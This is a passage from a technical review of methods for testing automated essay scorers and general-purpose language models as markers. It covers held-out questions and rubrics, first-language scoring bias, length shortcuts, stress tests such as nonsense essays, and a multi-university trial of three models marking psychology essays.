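| 4 | Based on a source text | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| 5 | Based on a source text | 0.730 | 0.630 |
| 6 | Based on a source text | 0.763 | 0.459 |
| 7 | Narrative | 0.757 | 0.256 |
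| 8 | Narrative | 0.647 | 0.235 |
| Average | | 0.720 | 0.481 |

The comparison is rough because the two engines have different designs, but the gap is large. It also varies widely between questions, at 0.10 for question 5 and 0.50 for question 7. The engine was close to useless on the two narrative questions, but someone who saw only the average of 0.481 would think it was mediocre on any new question.

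Li and Ng (2026), in *ICLE++*, object to this use of ASAP. Good stories and good arguments have different qualities and are scored with different rubrics, so they doubt it makes sense to score one type of essay with an engine trained largely on others. They would leave out one persuasive question and train on other persuasive questions. The right test depends on what the board plans to set. If all its questions are persuasive, the results for the narrative questions, 7 and 8, don't matter. If it is about to set a narrative question for the first time, it should leave both of these out of training at once, which is probably a harder test than the one in the table.

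An engine's results can be much steadier when the questions resemble one another. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google language model with 27 billion weights, on 480 essays on two TOEFL questions. Gayed then tested it on 12,100 essays on eight other TOEFL questions. All ten questions asked whether the writer agreed with a statement. The public data give the human scores only as low, medium or high, and the model matched that band on 77.8% of essays, with a QWK of 0.702. By question, the QWK ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730. The model did no better on the two new questions that were close in subject to the training questions.

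An earlier version of the model had a QWK of 0.828 on held-out essays on the two training questions. This was 0.126 higher than on the new questions, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of the new questions alone, because the earlier test used half-point scores. With three bands, a 2.5 in place of a 2.0 counts as an error of a whole band. Gayed also cites two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from the larger TOEFL collection. They reached 0.81 on test essays that answered the same eight questions as their training essays. They are a fairer comparison because they used the same three bands, though they also had far more training data.

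Testing a marker on a question left out of its training can still overstate how well it will do on new questions. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple scoring formula to the internal values of each of many components of a language model (1,024 of them in Llama 2), then reported the result from the component that did best on the left-out question. With their best model, the QWK averaged 0.654 and ranged from 0.521 to 0.718. They acknowledge that this doesn't allow a fair comparison with other methods. A board could choose a component this way only if it already had marks on the new question. Picking the best of many results also inflates the score by chance. If 1,000 components all had a true QWK of 0.60 and chance moved each result independently by a standard deviation of 0.015, the best would come out at about 0.65.

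Zhang and colleagues' own method, unlike the plain BERT in the table, trains on unscored essays from the left-out question. It raised the average QWK to 0.594. The method is reasonable for a board that collects all the essays before scoring any, but a board that promises a score within minutes could not use it.

Each round of the test trains a new model, so the board has results for eight models but then uses a ninth, trained on all the questions. D'Amour and colleagues' work implies that the ninth needs its own tests.

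If the engine fails on one question, training it on more questions may not help. When Chi and colleagues removed question 7 from one model's training data, its average QWK on question 8 rose by 5.8%, even though both are narrative questions. Scoring a few essays on the new question may help more. Choi and colleagues trained an engine on 32 scored essays per question, plus unscored essays on the same question, and used another 32 scored essays to tune it. It reached 91.2% of the QWK that their basic engine achieved with about 1,000 scored essays. But they chose the scored essays to cover the range of scores evenly, and a board would have to mark more than 64 to find such a set.

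### Leaving out rubrics

Some vendors claim their product can mark to any rubric the customer supplies. An evaluator can test this claim by training the engine on essays scored under several rubrics, then having it mark essays under a different one.

In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) tested an essay marker on rubrics it had not been trained on. They used 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. People had scored every essay on five levels under six rubrics, two for each of three skills. One rubric covered the use of counterarguments, and another covered the avoidance of logical fallacies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on the four rubrics for two of the skills. They then had it score new essays using the text of the other two rubrics. Leaving out both rubrics for a skill matters because a model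 trained on one might already have learned much of what the other requires.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as QWK and tends to give similar values. On Li and Ng's essays, for instance, two human markers had an alpha of 0.755 and a QWK of 0.805.

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, new rubrics and new essays | 39.9% | 0.346 |
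| Fine-tuned Llama, new rubrics but familiar essays | 47.0% | 0.412 |
| GPT-5, given the rubric but no scored examples | 53.2% | 0.476 |

In the second row, the training data included the test essays with their human scores under the four other rubrics, which raised exact agreement by seven points. A company that re-marks its old essays under a new rubric and tests its engine on them could get the same boost without noticing, because the engine has already learned from those essays. It would lose that advantage on next year's essays.

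All these results are far too low for a high-stakes exam, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from the change of rubric. To find out, a tester needs the same model's results on new essays under the rubrics it was trained on. If agreement there were 45%, the new rubrics would account for only about five points, and the main problem would be that the model judged critical thinking poorly even under familiar rubrics. The six rubrics also cover quite different qualities, so an engine might mark more accurately when a board makes only a small revision to an existing rubric.

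This design is harder to run than leaving out questions, because few boards have essays that people have scored under several rubrics. A board that has already written its new rubric can more simply have people mark a sample of essays under it and compare the engine's scores with theirs, as long as none of those essays were in the training data.

### Separating results by group

An engine can pass the usual checks while marking one group badly. Suppose 1,000 candidates take an exam and 100 of them belong to group B. In both groups, the human scores have the same average and a variance of 1. The engine is right on average for the other 900 but gives group B one point too little.

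| | Other candidates (900) | Group B (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average engine score minus human score | 0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average squared gap | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Squared gap expected by chance | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SMD | 0 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The squared gap expected by chance is the sum of the two variances plus the square of the difference between the averages. The engine's scores have a variance of 1 within each group and 1.09 over all candidates. The QWK for all candidates is therefore 1 − 0.6/2.1, or 0.71. That is above the usual minimum of 0.70, and the SMD is within the limit of 0.15, so the board would approve an engine that marks a tenth of its candidates a full point too low on average.

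Averaging over questions can hide just as much. An engine with a QWK of 0.76 on each of seven questions and 0.30 on the eighth still averages 0.70.

Gayed's test on TOEFL essays shows a similar problem in real writing. The collection has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of eleven languages, and the overall agreement rate for every language was between 75.6% and 79.8%. The differences appeared only when Gayed separated the essays by the band the human markers had given them.

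| First language | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, medium band | Agreement, high band | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | 0.531 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% | 0.671 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | 0.703 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | 0.679 |

Whenever the model disagreed with human markers about a high-band essay, it put the essay in the medium band. If a university required the high band, 48% of the Japanese speakers whom human markers had placed in that band would miss out under the model's marking, compared with 14% of the German speakers. Within each band, the model gave speakers of European languages an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points more than speakers of East Asian languages, on a scale that runs to 5.

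The number of training essays from each language group does not explain these differences in scoring. Korean speakers wrote 56 of the 480 training essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers slightly high. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and the model also scored them low for their band.

The data can't rule out an innocent explanation. The high band covers scores of 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0, and perhaps more of the Japanese speakers' essays deserved only a 4.0. Suppose an engine has no bias but marks 30% of all essays half a point too low. If 60% of one group's high-band essays are at 4.0, 18% of them drop out of the band. If 20% of another group's are at 4.0, only 6% drop out. Gayed notes that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, tested by other researchers, also overrated German speakers, with an SMD of 0.29. The pattern is therefore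 less likely to be peculiar to one model, but the GPT-3.5 test used essays and bands from the same collection, so it has the same weakness. To settle the question, ETS, which runs TOEFL, could release the original scores, or someone could pay for a second marking. At five minutes an essay, two people marking 150 high-band essays from each of two groups would need about 50 hours in total.

Comparing groups without matching essays on their human scores is misleading. Human markers put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so even a perfect model would give German speakers higher scores on average. QWK alone can mislead too. It is lowest for German speakers partly because their human scores vary little. In the invented exam, an engine with an average squared gap of 0.5 between its scores and the human scores has a QWK of 0.75. If both sets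 of scores had a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap would give a QWK of only 0.50. Average differences at each human score are easier to interpret.

Groups can also be too broad to show which writers a model marks unfairly. Fan (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, reports that two fine-tuned models scored second-language writers too low, particularly the strong ones. Training on matched pairs of essays reduced the bias by 39.9%. It is a small study by a high-school student, but the pattern is like Gayed's for East Asian speakers. Narrower groups, however, contain fewer essays. Only 15 of the German speakers' essays were in the low band, so the model's 20% agreement on those means very little. Ormerod also found larger subgroup differences than expected and recommended reducing them, for example by adjusting the cut-off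 points between scores. Before doing so, a board would have to know whether the differences came from bias or from real differences in writing.

### Essay length as a shortcut

An engine trained on real human scores could learn to score essays by length, as the invented toy engine did, because longer essays tend to get higher scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between essay length and human scores, ranging from 0.58 to 0.80 on individual questions. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 on a newer version of ASAP. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a scorer that used only length did better than every small language model tested.

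Some of the correlation between essay length and score is legitimate, since students who know more tend to write more in a timed exam. But a marker can also learn to rely on length from the scored essays used to train it. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports a median correlation of just 0.42 between essay length and the scores given by 18 language models that had not been trained on any scored essays.

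One way to test whether an engine relies on essay length is to use essays of similar length. Li and Ng assembled 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, most of them between 500 and 600 words. They took engines that had done well on ASAP and retrained them on the new essays. The best engine had a QWK of 0.760 on ASAP and 0.399 on the new collection, with the same questions in training and test. On ASAP, the number of different words in an essay had a correlation of 0.69 with its score. No feature of that kind had a correlation above 0.31 on the new essays.

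Length is probably only part of the reason for the drop. The new collection is less than a tenth the size of ASAP, and 90% of its essays have one of three adjacent scores, which tends to lower QWK. But two human markers still reached a QWK of 0.805 on the same essays, so the differences in quality were detectable. Because Li and Ng retrained the engines, their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a school used an engine trained on timed essays to mark homework with a word limit. To find out, the school would have to run that engine on the homework without retraining it.

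A cheaper test uses essays that have already been collected. Testers repeat several sentences in each of 100 essays and count how many scores rise. It is also worth checking whether the engine processes long essays to the end, because some don't. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, explain that many language models accept only a fixed amount of text, and developers often cut off the rest. If replacing the last paragraph of a long essay with a shopping list leaves its score exactly the same, the engine may never have processed that paragraph.

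### Altering essays

Repeating sentences is one of many changes a tester can make to an essay while keeping everything else the same. Some changes should not affect the score, such as changing a character's name or using British instead of American spelling. Others should lower it, such as putting the sentences in random order. It is best to write down the expected effect before running the engine, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

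Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, assembled a large set of stress tests. They added song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences, political speeches and false statements to ASAP essays, deleted beginnings and endings, introduced grammatical mistakes, and shuffled sentences. The changes amounted to 10% to 25% of an essay's length. In tests of five scoring programs, even adding unrelated material equal to 25% of an essay's length did not lower the scores, and on average it raised them. Human raters took off about three or four points on a ten-point scale. The programs' scores went up by one point on some tests and down by no more than two on others.

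*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three neural scorers, one of them based on BERT, on 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP questions. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10%, 2% and 3%, and where a score changed, it was about as likely to rise as to fall. The BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its QWK after the researchers deleted the least influential quarter of the words. The scorers had apparently learned to judge essays mainly by which words they contained. They still had QWKs between 0.74 and 0.78 on ordinary essays, in which good vocabulary and good organisation usually go together.

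These programs are old, so their failure rates don't apply to current engines, but the tests are still useful. A computer can easily produce thousands of altered essays, but deciding what scores they deserve takes much more work. When Singla and colleagues replaced words with similar ones, two experienced raters thought the score should fall in only 78% of cases. If a tester had assumed that every altered essay deserved a lower score, the engine would have appeared to fail on some essays it had scored correctly. The raters also had an advantage over ordinary markers because they saw the original beside the altered version. In Kabra and colleagues' study, the raters knew the original's score. A fairer comparison would mix altered essays into a normal batch without telling the markers.

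The average change in score can also be misleading. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average change is zero. Kabra and colleagues therefore report the share of scores that rose, the share that fell, and the size of the changes in each direction.

### Nonsense and copied text

The most famous stress test of an essay marker used BABEL, a program developed by Les Perelman, a critic of automated marking. It turns three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. According to Kabra and colleagues, Perelman showed in 2014 that such essays consistently got 5 or 6 out of 6 from e-rater, the ETS engine used on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam.

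When Kabra and colleagues ran a nonsense BABEL essay about laughter through their five scoring programs, it got 53, 53, 44, 41 and 19 out of 60. Perelman had argued that engines reward obscure vocabulary. Singla and colleagues found no evidence for this in their three scorers, where words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score and common words raised it. A developer who sees an engine accept nonsense therefore can't tell from that alone why it did, and penalising rare words might not fix the problem.

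Copied text is a more realistic threat, because students copy from the passage they are supposed to discuss. It is also harder to test, since good essays quote the passage too. The tester needs human-scored essays with different amounts of copying, to see whether the engine's score falls as the student's own contribution shrinks.

Testers can easily produce off-topic essays by submitting answers to a different question, but this can overstate how well an engine detects them, because some mismatches are obvious, such as an essay on library censorship submitted for a question about patience. A memorised essay on a related subject, with the right keywords in the introduction, is closer to what a coached student might submit. In *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019), shuffled essays were much harder to detect than off-topic ones, so success on one kind of bad essay is weak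 evidence of success on another.

### What the testing agencies reply

Testing agencies reply that these experiments test an engine alone, whereas a real exam has other safeguards. They screen out abnormal answers, as Texas does with its screening codes, and check that the engine agrees with human markers about as well as the markers agree with each other.

The first half of this reply has some support. Singla and colleagues built a separate screen that measures how predictable an essay's wording is and flags essays that are unusual for student writing. On one question, it caught every shuffled essay and every BABEL essay and accepted 99.1% of ordinary ones. At that rate, an exam with 100,000 candidates would send about 900 ordinary essays to human markers, which a board could manage. An engine that gives nonsense 53 out of 60 may do no harm if a screen catches the nonsense first, so a fair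 test has to include the whole system.

But a screen catches only essays that look strange. Singla and colleagues' screen missed about one in six of the essays with substituted words, and a fluent memorised essay has ordinary wording. A screen also wouldn't help a Japanese speaker whose good essay gets too low a score, because nothing about the essay is abnormal.

An engine must agree with human markers, but agreement is measured mostly on ordinary essays. If two candidates in 1,000 submit nonsense and the engine gives both a top score, exact agreement falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The engine in the group B example would also pass a test of agreement. The reply is much stronger where a person also marks every essay, because they would notice nonsense. When Singla and colleagues wrote, some agencies did this, but others, including Ohio's school system, relied on the engine alone for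 most essays.

### Differences nobody thought of

A stress test covers only the differences that someone thought to include. One of the two programs that gave the BABEL essay 53 out of 60 used a two-stage design intended to catch shuffled and off-topic essays, but Kabra and colleagues tried a different kind of bad essay. This result comes from a single essay. Still, a developer who also trains an engine to reject BABEL essays won't know how it will score another kind of bad essay.

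The available essays also limit the tests. Gayed's 12,100 essays date from 2006 and 2007, so none of the writers had help from a chatbot, and no split of the collection could show how the model would score writers who did. An engine can also fail only when differences combine. It might handle a new question and second-language writers well separately, but fail when second-language writers answer a new question. Most boards have too few scored essays to test more than a handful of such combinations.

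Reading the worst disagreements sometimes reveals a difference nobody had planned to test. The human markers and the model disagreed by two bands on only two of Gayed's 12,100 essays, which the markers rated low and the model rated high. Both essays read like competent work but stopped in the middle of a sentence. Perhaps the markers had seen more of the text than the collection preserves, or perhaps the essays were incomplete and the model didn't penalise that. A board could now test how its engine handles such essays by cutting the endings off 100 good ones and having both people and the engine score them.

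## Testing general-purpose language models as markers

The tests described so far compare new essays with the ones a scoring engine learned from. A lecturer can also give an essay and a rubric to a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and ask for a mark without training anything. This may take only a click. Copeland (2026) points out in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that companies selling course software already advertise built-in AI grading. But neither the lecturer nor the university knows what data the model was trained on, so they can't tell which essays are unlike it.

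### Unknown training data and changing versions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) listed details of 32 language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They could give the amount of training text for Meta's LLaMA models and for BLOOM, an open scientific project, but not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Even a published total would not show whether the text included first-year biology essays, or essays with marks attached.

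Some earlier tests are hard to interpret because the ASAP essays and their scores are public. A language model may have learned from them, so a good result could be partly due to memorization. Leaving out one essay question to see how the model handles unfamiliar essays doesn't solve this, because only the developer could remove that question from the training data. A university can still test the model on essays that have never been online.

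The model can also change while the essays stay the same. A company may replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, and a lecturer may reword the instructions. In the earlier notation, $P^{te}$ is unchanged but $f$ is a different model, so comparing this year's essays with last year's would not reveal the change.

### Three models and 761 psychology essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) reports a test of three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real undergraduate work. OpRaise is a research project led from the University of Cambridge. For the test, 125 psychology students at three UK universities volunteered 761 essays and reports, which they had written for 87 assignments and which already had official marks out of 100. The researchers gave the models no marked examples to imitate.

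*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the project's full research paper, gives more detailed results. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the instructions for each model and tested the models on the other 608. The table shows how often each model put an essay in the same degree band as the human marker. A First needs a mark of at least 70, an upper second 60, a lower second 50 and a third 40, and anything lower is a fail. The combined mark is an average of the three models' marks, with more weight on the models that had been more accurate at that university.

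| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same band, Claude | 55% | 48% | 37% |
| Same band, Gemini | 62% | 57% | 34% |
| Same band, GPT | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| Same band, combined mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| QWK, combined mark | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average gap from human mark | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 8.3 points |

OpRaise's summary gives the range of agreement as 35% to 65%, although the highest figure in its own table is 63%.

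A useful comparison is a rule that gives every essay a 65. At Cambridge, 53% of the test essays had human marks in the 60s, so this rule would get the band right 53% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the combined mark. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% had marks in the 60s. The models tended to rank better essays above worse ones, which the rule cannot do, but they got the degree band right there only about as often as the rule would.

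The human marks are an imperfect standard. Each essay had one official mark, so nobody knows how often a second marker would have agreed. In older studies of university marking, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. GPT's marks had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks at Cambridge, which is within that range. The best model at each of the other two universities was just below it.

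The models were much less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan's students had more marks at the extremes, where the models did worst, but Corsi and colleagues calculate that the different mix of grades explains only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point difference. The rest came from larger errors on essays in the same band. Adjusting Cambridge's results for Manchester Metropolitan's grades would therefore have missed most of the difference. The Cambridge essays were all written for exams, while Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework and included research reports. The human marking may also have been less consistent at Manchester Metropolitan, and the study can't separate these explanations.

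### Instructions that work for one model

Before the main test, the researchers tried 27 sets of instructions on each model. They varied how much of the rubric to include, whether to state the usual share of each grade, and whether the model should mark directly, consider each criterion, or choose a band first. Gemini's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the instructions, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5.

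The best instructions differed for each model, and some sensible ideas did not work. Including the full rubric made Gemini's marks 1.3 points less accurate on average and did not help the other two models. Stating the usual share of each grade reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT. A warning that language models tend to give middling marks, with an instruction to use the full scale, improved none of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

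The instructions that worked best for Gemini overall ranked only 18th of 27 sets on the Cambridge essays. This part of the study included just 27 Cambridge essays, so the ranking may be due to chance. Even so, a university that borrows another's instructions has no good reason to expect the same results.

### Marks drawn to the middle

All three models gave weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. These are the average gaps for the combined mark across the three universities:

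| Human mark | Average model mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When human markers' scores for two essays differ by ten points, the models' scores differ by only about three points on average. This is a serious fault in a degree exam, because the models would usually mark a First-class essay below a First.

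Part of the pattern would appear even if the models were excellent, because an essay with a very high mark has often had a generous marker. Suppose the average mark is 63 and the correlation between two equally strict human markers is 0.6. Essays that the first marker gives 75 will get an average of $63 + 0.6 \times 12$, or about 70, from the second, even though the second marker is not avoiding high marks. With a correlation of 0.47, the lowest in the older studies, the average would still be nearly 69. The models gave such essays about 64, so they probably do pull marks toward the middle, though by less than it appears from the table.

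The researchers tried to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks, to offset its general harshness, reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the human spread worked less well, because it can also enlarge errors. If two essays both deserve 60 and the model gives them 58 and 62, doubling every mark's distance from 60 changes those marks to 56 and 64, which doubles both errors. For Claude, shifting and stretching the marks raised QWK but left the average error at 7.6 points, slightly worse than with no correction.

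### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. Its report described the links between these features and human marks as "broadly negligible". The later paper qualified this, reporting that length and vocabulary predicted both human and model marks, while sentence complexity predicted only the models' marks.

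Six summary measures of the writing, together with the university, accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and between 32% and 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Some difference was inevitable because human marks also vary with the marker's strictness and mood, which no measure of the text can predict. As with scoring engines, these correlations don't prove that a model uses length as a shortcut.

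At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined mark was 6.0 points too low on research and lab reports but only 1.4 points too low on coursework essays. The university knows which assignments are reports before marking begins, so it could have planned for this difference, but only after a trial that included reports had revealed it.

### A separate study with higher average marks

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covered a separate study that seems to contradict OpRaise, whose models marked too low on average. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. The human marks averaged 66.1. ChatGPT's average ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher, depending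 on the version and how the researchers used it. It was higher in seven of eight cases, though in one of the seven the difference was small enough to be chance.

ChatGPT's marks in the study by Kay and colleagues also shift toward the middle, and more strongly. According to a statistical model they fitted to the results, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to an essay with a human mark of 80.

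The two findings are compatible because the average depends on where the "middle" is. Suppose a model agrees with human markers on average at a mark of $c$, and each extra point from a human adds only $b$ points to the model's mark:

$$\text{model mark} = c + b\,(\text{human mark} - c)$$

The difference between the two averages is then

$$(1-b)\,(c - \text{average human mark})$$

In OpRaise, $c$ was about 60, $b$ was 0.27 and the average human mark was about 63.5. The formula gives 0.73 × (60 − 63.5), or −2.6, close to the −2.5 that Corsi and colleagues reported. If $c$ had been 70, the models would have marked 4.7 points too high on average while still marking the very best essays too low.

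In Kay and colleagues' study, how the researchers entered the essays seems to have moved this middle point. GPT-5.1's marks averaged 3.6 points below the human marks when it received only the rubric and one essay, but 7.3 points above when it received the essays one after another in the same conversation, with the same rubric and essays. The researchers could not explain this 11-point difference, which is larger than a degree band. A lecturer could easily cause it by marking a pile of essays without starting a new conversation for each one.

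Giving ChatGPT human marks and feedback as examples helped only a little. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics with more specific descriptions might help more, since "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" are hard to tell apart. OpRaise found that full rubrics didn't help, but it used the universities' existing rubrics, not ones rewritten for a machine, so it didn't test this idea.

### Why repeatability is not accuracy

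People often see a chatbot give different answers to the same question, so they may take consistent marks as a sign of quality. OpRaise had each model re-mark 100 essays over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. In the research paper's larger test of 165 essays, GPT's marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of only 0.73 points.

A program that gives every essay a 62 is perfectly repeatable. Repeating a measurement reduces only the part of the error that changes from one run to the next. If a model's systematic errors have a typical size of $B$ and its marks vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ runs has a typical error of

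$$\sqrt{B^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

GPT's typical error on the test essays was 9.6 points. With $s$ at 0.73, averaging even an unlimited number of runs would reduce this error by only about 0.03 points.

Asking a different model is not much better, because the models tended to make the same errors. All three marked too high or all three marked too low on 63% of essays, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's. If someone gave an essay ten points too many, three accurate models would all appear to mark it too low. But the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people, so a university that used agreement between models to estimate their accuracy would have rated them most accurate there.

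A model may also give different results when it repeats the same task. OpRaise used the setting that makes a model's output vary least, but chatbot users usually can't change that setting. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary website and found that repeated marks for a single criterion often varied by several points. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models on a medical assessment task, ran each model three times. Several were flawless when they finished the task but failed to complete it on at least one run.

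### Can people foresee the errors?

A lecturer might try a model on a few ordinary essays before trusting it with the rest. In OpRaise, this would have been misleading, because the combined mark was only 3.8 points off on average for essays with human marks from 60 to 64. The lecturer would have seen good results but learned little about the mark's accuracy on the best and worst work.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference. They showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They trained a program on nearly 19,000 of these judgements to predict when people would change their minds, then compared the predicted beliefs with eight models' actual answers.

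When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. For a hypothetical cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right, GPT-4 scored worst of the eight models, at 0.379, because its successes led people to expect too much. But the differences were small, since the best score was only 0.392.

A better model can therefore do more harm if people misjudge its limits. Suppose a school has 100 short answers, 100 essays and 100 stories to mark. Model 1 marks only the short answers well. A teacher sees it fail on an essay and uses it only for short answers, so all 100 of its marks are right. Model 2 also marks essays well, so the teacher uses it for the stories too, and it marks all 100 of them wrongly. Although Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 at every task, a third of the marks it gives to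 students are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty at which models could be trusted completely. They tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text, and asked people how hard the questions seemed. The models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human judgement was a useful guide on average. But with few exceptions, the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. Newer models were right more often, but when they didn't answer correctly, they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than to avoid answering. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

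The models tested in these two studies are now outdated, and neither study covered models that reason at length before answering. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), five recent models answered nearly all of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge, a pattern an expert might well have predicted. However, judging an essay is a different task from answering a question with a known answer, so better results on such questions don't show that people can foresee errors in essay marking.

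In OpRaise, the models' reported confidence did not help identify errors. Each model reported nearly the same confidence for every essay, and for GPT and Gemini, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Perhaps intuition fails because people group tasks by subject, when what matters is the abilities each one requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes 18 scales for rating how much a task demands of each of several general abilities. Each scale comes with a written rubric that people can understand and apply to any question. The method works roughly like this:

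1. Rate each question in a large test on all the scales.
2. Record which questions a particular model gets right.
3. Train a second program, called an assessor, to predict success from the ratings.
4. Rate a new question and use the assessor to predict whether the model will get it right.

The assessor reportedly predicts success well on individual questions it has not seen, including those from new tasks and new tests. This is an argument against treating a language model's failures as unforeseeable. A question from an unfamiliar subject can still place familiar demands on the model. The method also doesn't require knowing what was in the training data.

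To use it for marking, a university would first have to decide what counts as success, for example a mark within five points of the average of two human markers. It would then need to rate the demands of judging each essay, such as how much specialist knowledge it takes. In OpRaise, the human mark alone explained 62% to 69% of the variation in each model's errors, so the errors were far from random. But the university doesn't have the human mark when it needs the prediction. It would have to find something it knows in advance, such as whether the work is a report or an essay, that predicts the errors nearly as well. An assessor trained on one version of a model would also need new results from the next version.

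### More favourable results

Wut, Chan and Wong (2026) compared AI and human marks on 126 assignments by business students and found only small differences. That is encouraging if the university wants to know a class's average mark, but weaker evidence about individual students, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In Kay and colleagues' study, the averages usually differed by only a few points, but the overall marks for individual essays were up to 24 points too low or 21 too high.

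Han and Zheng (2026) found that an AI marker was more consistent than human raters, whose scores varied with their professional background and how they read the rubric. The AI marker was also generally more generous, and its scores varied slightly over time. They recommend combining AI and human marking. Consistency benefits students because their marks depend less on who reads the essay, but the benefit is smaller if the AI consistently undervalues the same kind of work.

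The results at Cambridge are also fairly favourable, since GPT's marks agreed with the human ones about as well as human markers have agreed with each other in some studies. A newer model might do better, and at more universities. OpRaise ran its tests in March 2026 and could not use some larger models because of privacy rules or companies' limits on how fast researchers could use them. By the time Kay and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI had moved on to version 5.5. These results are therefore better evidence of what a trial has to measure than of how accurate the latest models are.

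### How to run a local trial

OpRaise recommends that each university test the exact system it is considering on its own assignments. The steps below draw on the project's test method and its shortcomings.

1. **Write down the whole set-up.** Record the model version, the instructions, the settings, the way files are converted to text, and whether each essay gets a new conversation. If the model comes as a button in other software, ask the vendor which version it uses and how much notice the university will get of a change.
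2. **Collect essays that have never been online.** Get the students' consent and a guarantee that the company won't keep the essays or train on them. Include every type of assignment and extra essays from both ends of the scale. With 40 essays in a band, and gaps between model and human marks that vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error on the average gap is about 2.5 points.
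3. **Have two people mark each essay independently.** This shows how much human markers disagree, which OpRaise could not measure on its own essays.
4. **Decide what result would be good enough.** Do this before seeing any of the model's marks, and set limits for each band and type of assignment as well as for the average.
5. **Choose the instructions on one part of the essays and test them on the rest.** The best of 27 sets of instructions will look better than it is on the essays used to choose it.
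6. **Run the test, and repeat part of it.** Mark perhaps 50 of the essays five times on different days. Count missing marks and failed runs too.
7. **Compare the marks in a way that allows for luck.** Group the essays by the first human marker's score, then compare the model's average in each group with the second marker's. In the earlier example, essays that the first marker gave 75 got 70 from the second and 64 from the model. The fair estimate of the model's harshness is 6 points, not 11. Also check whether the model does better than giving every essay the most common grade.
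8. **Repeat the trial after every change of model, instructions or software.** Keep the marked essays for this purpose, so that most of the repeat needs no new human marking.

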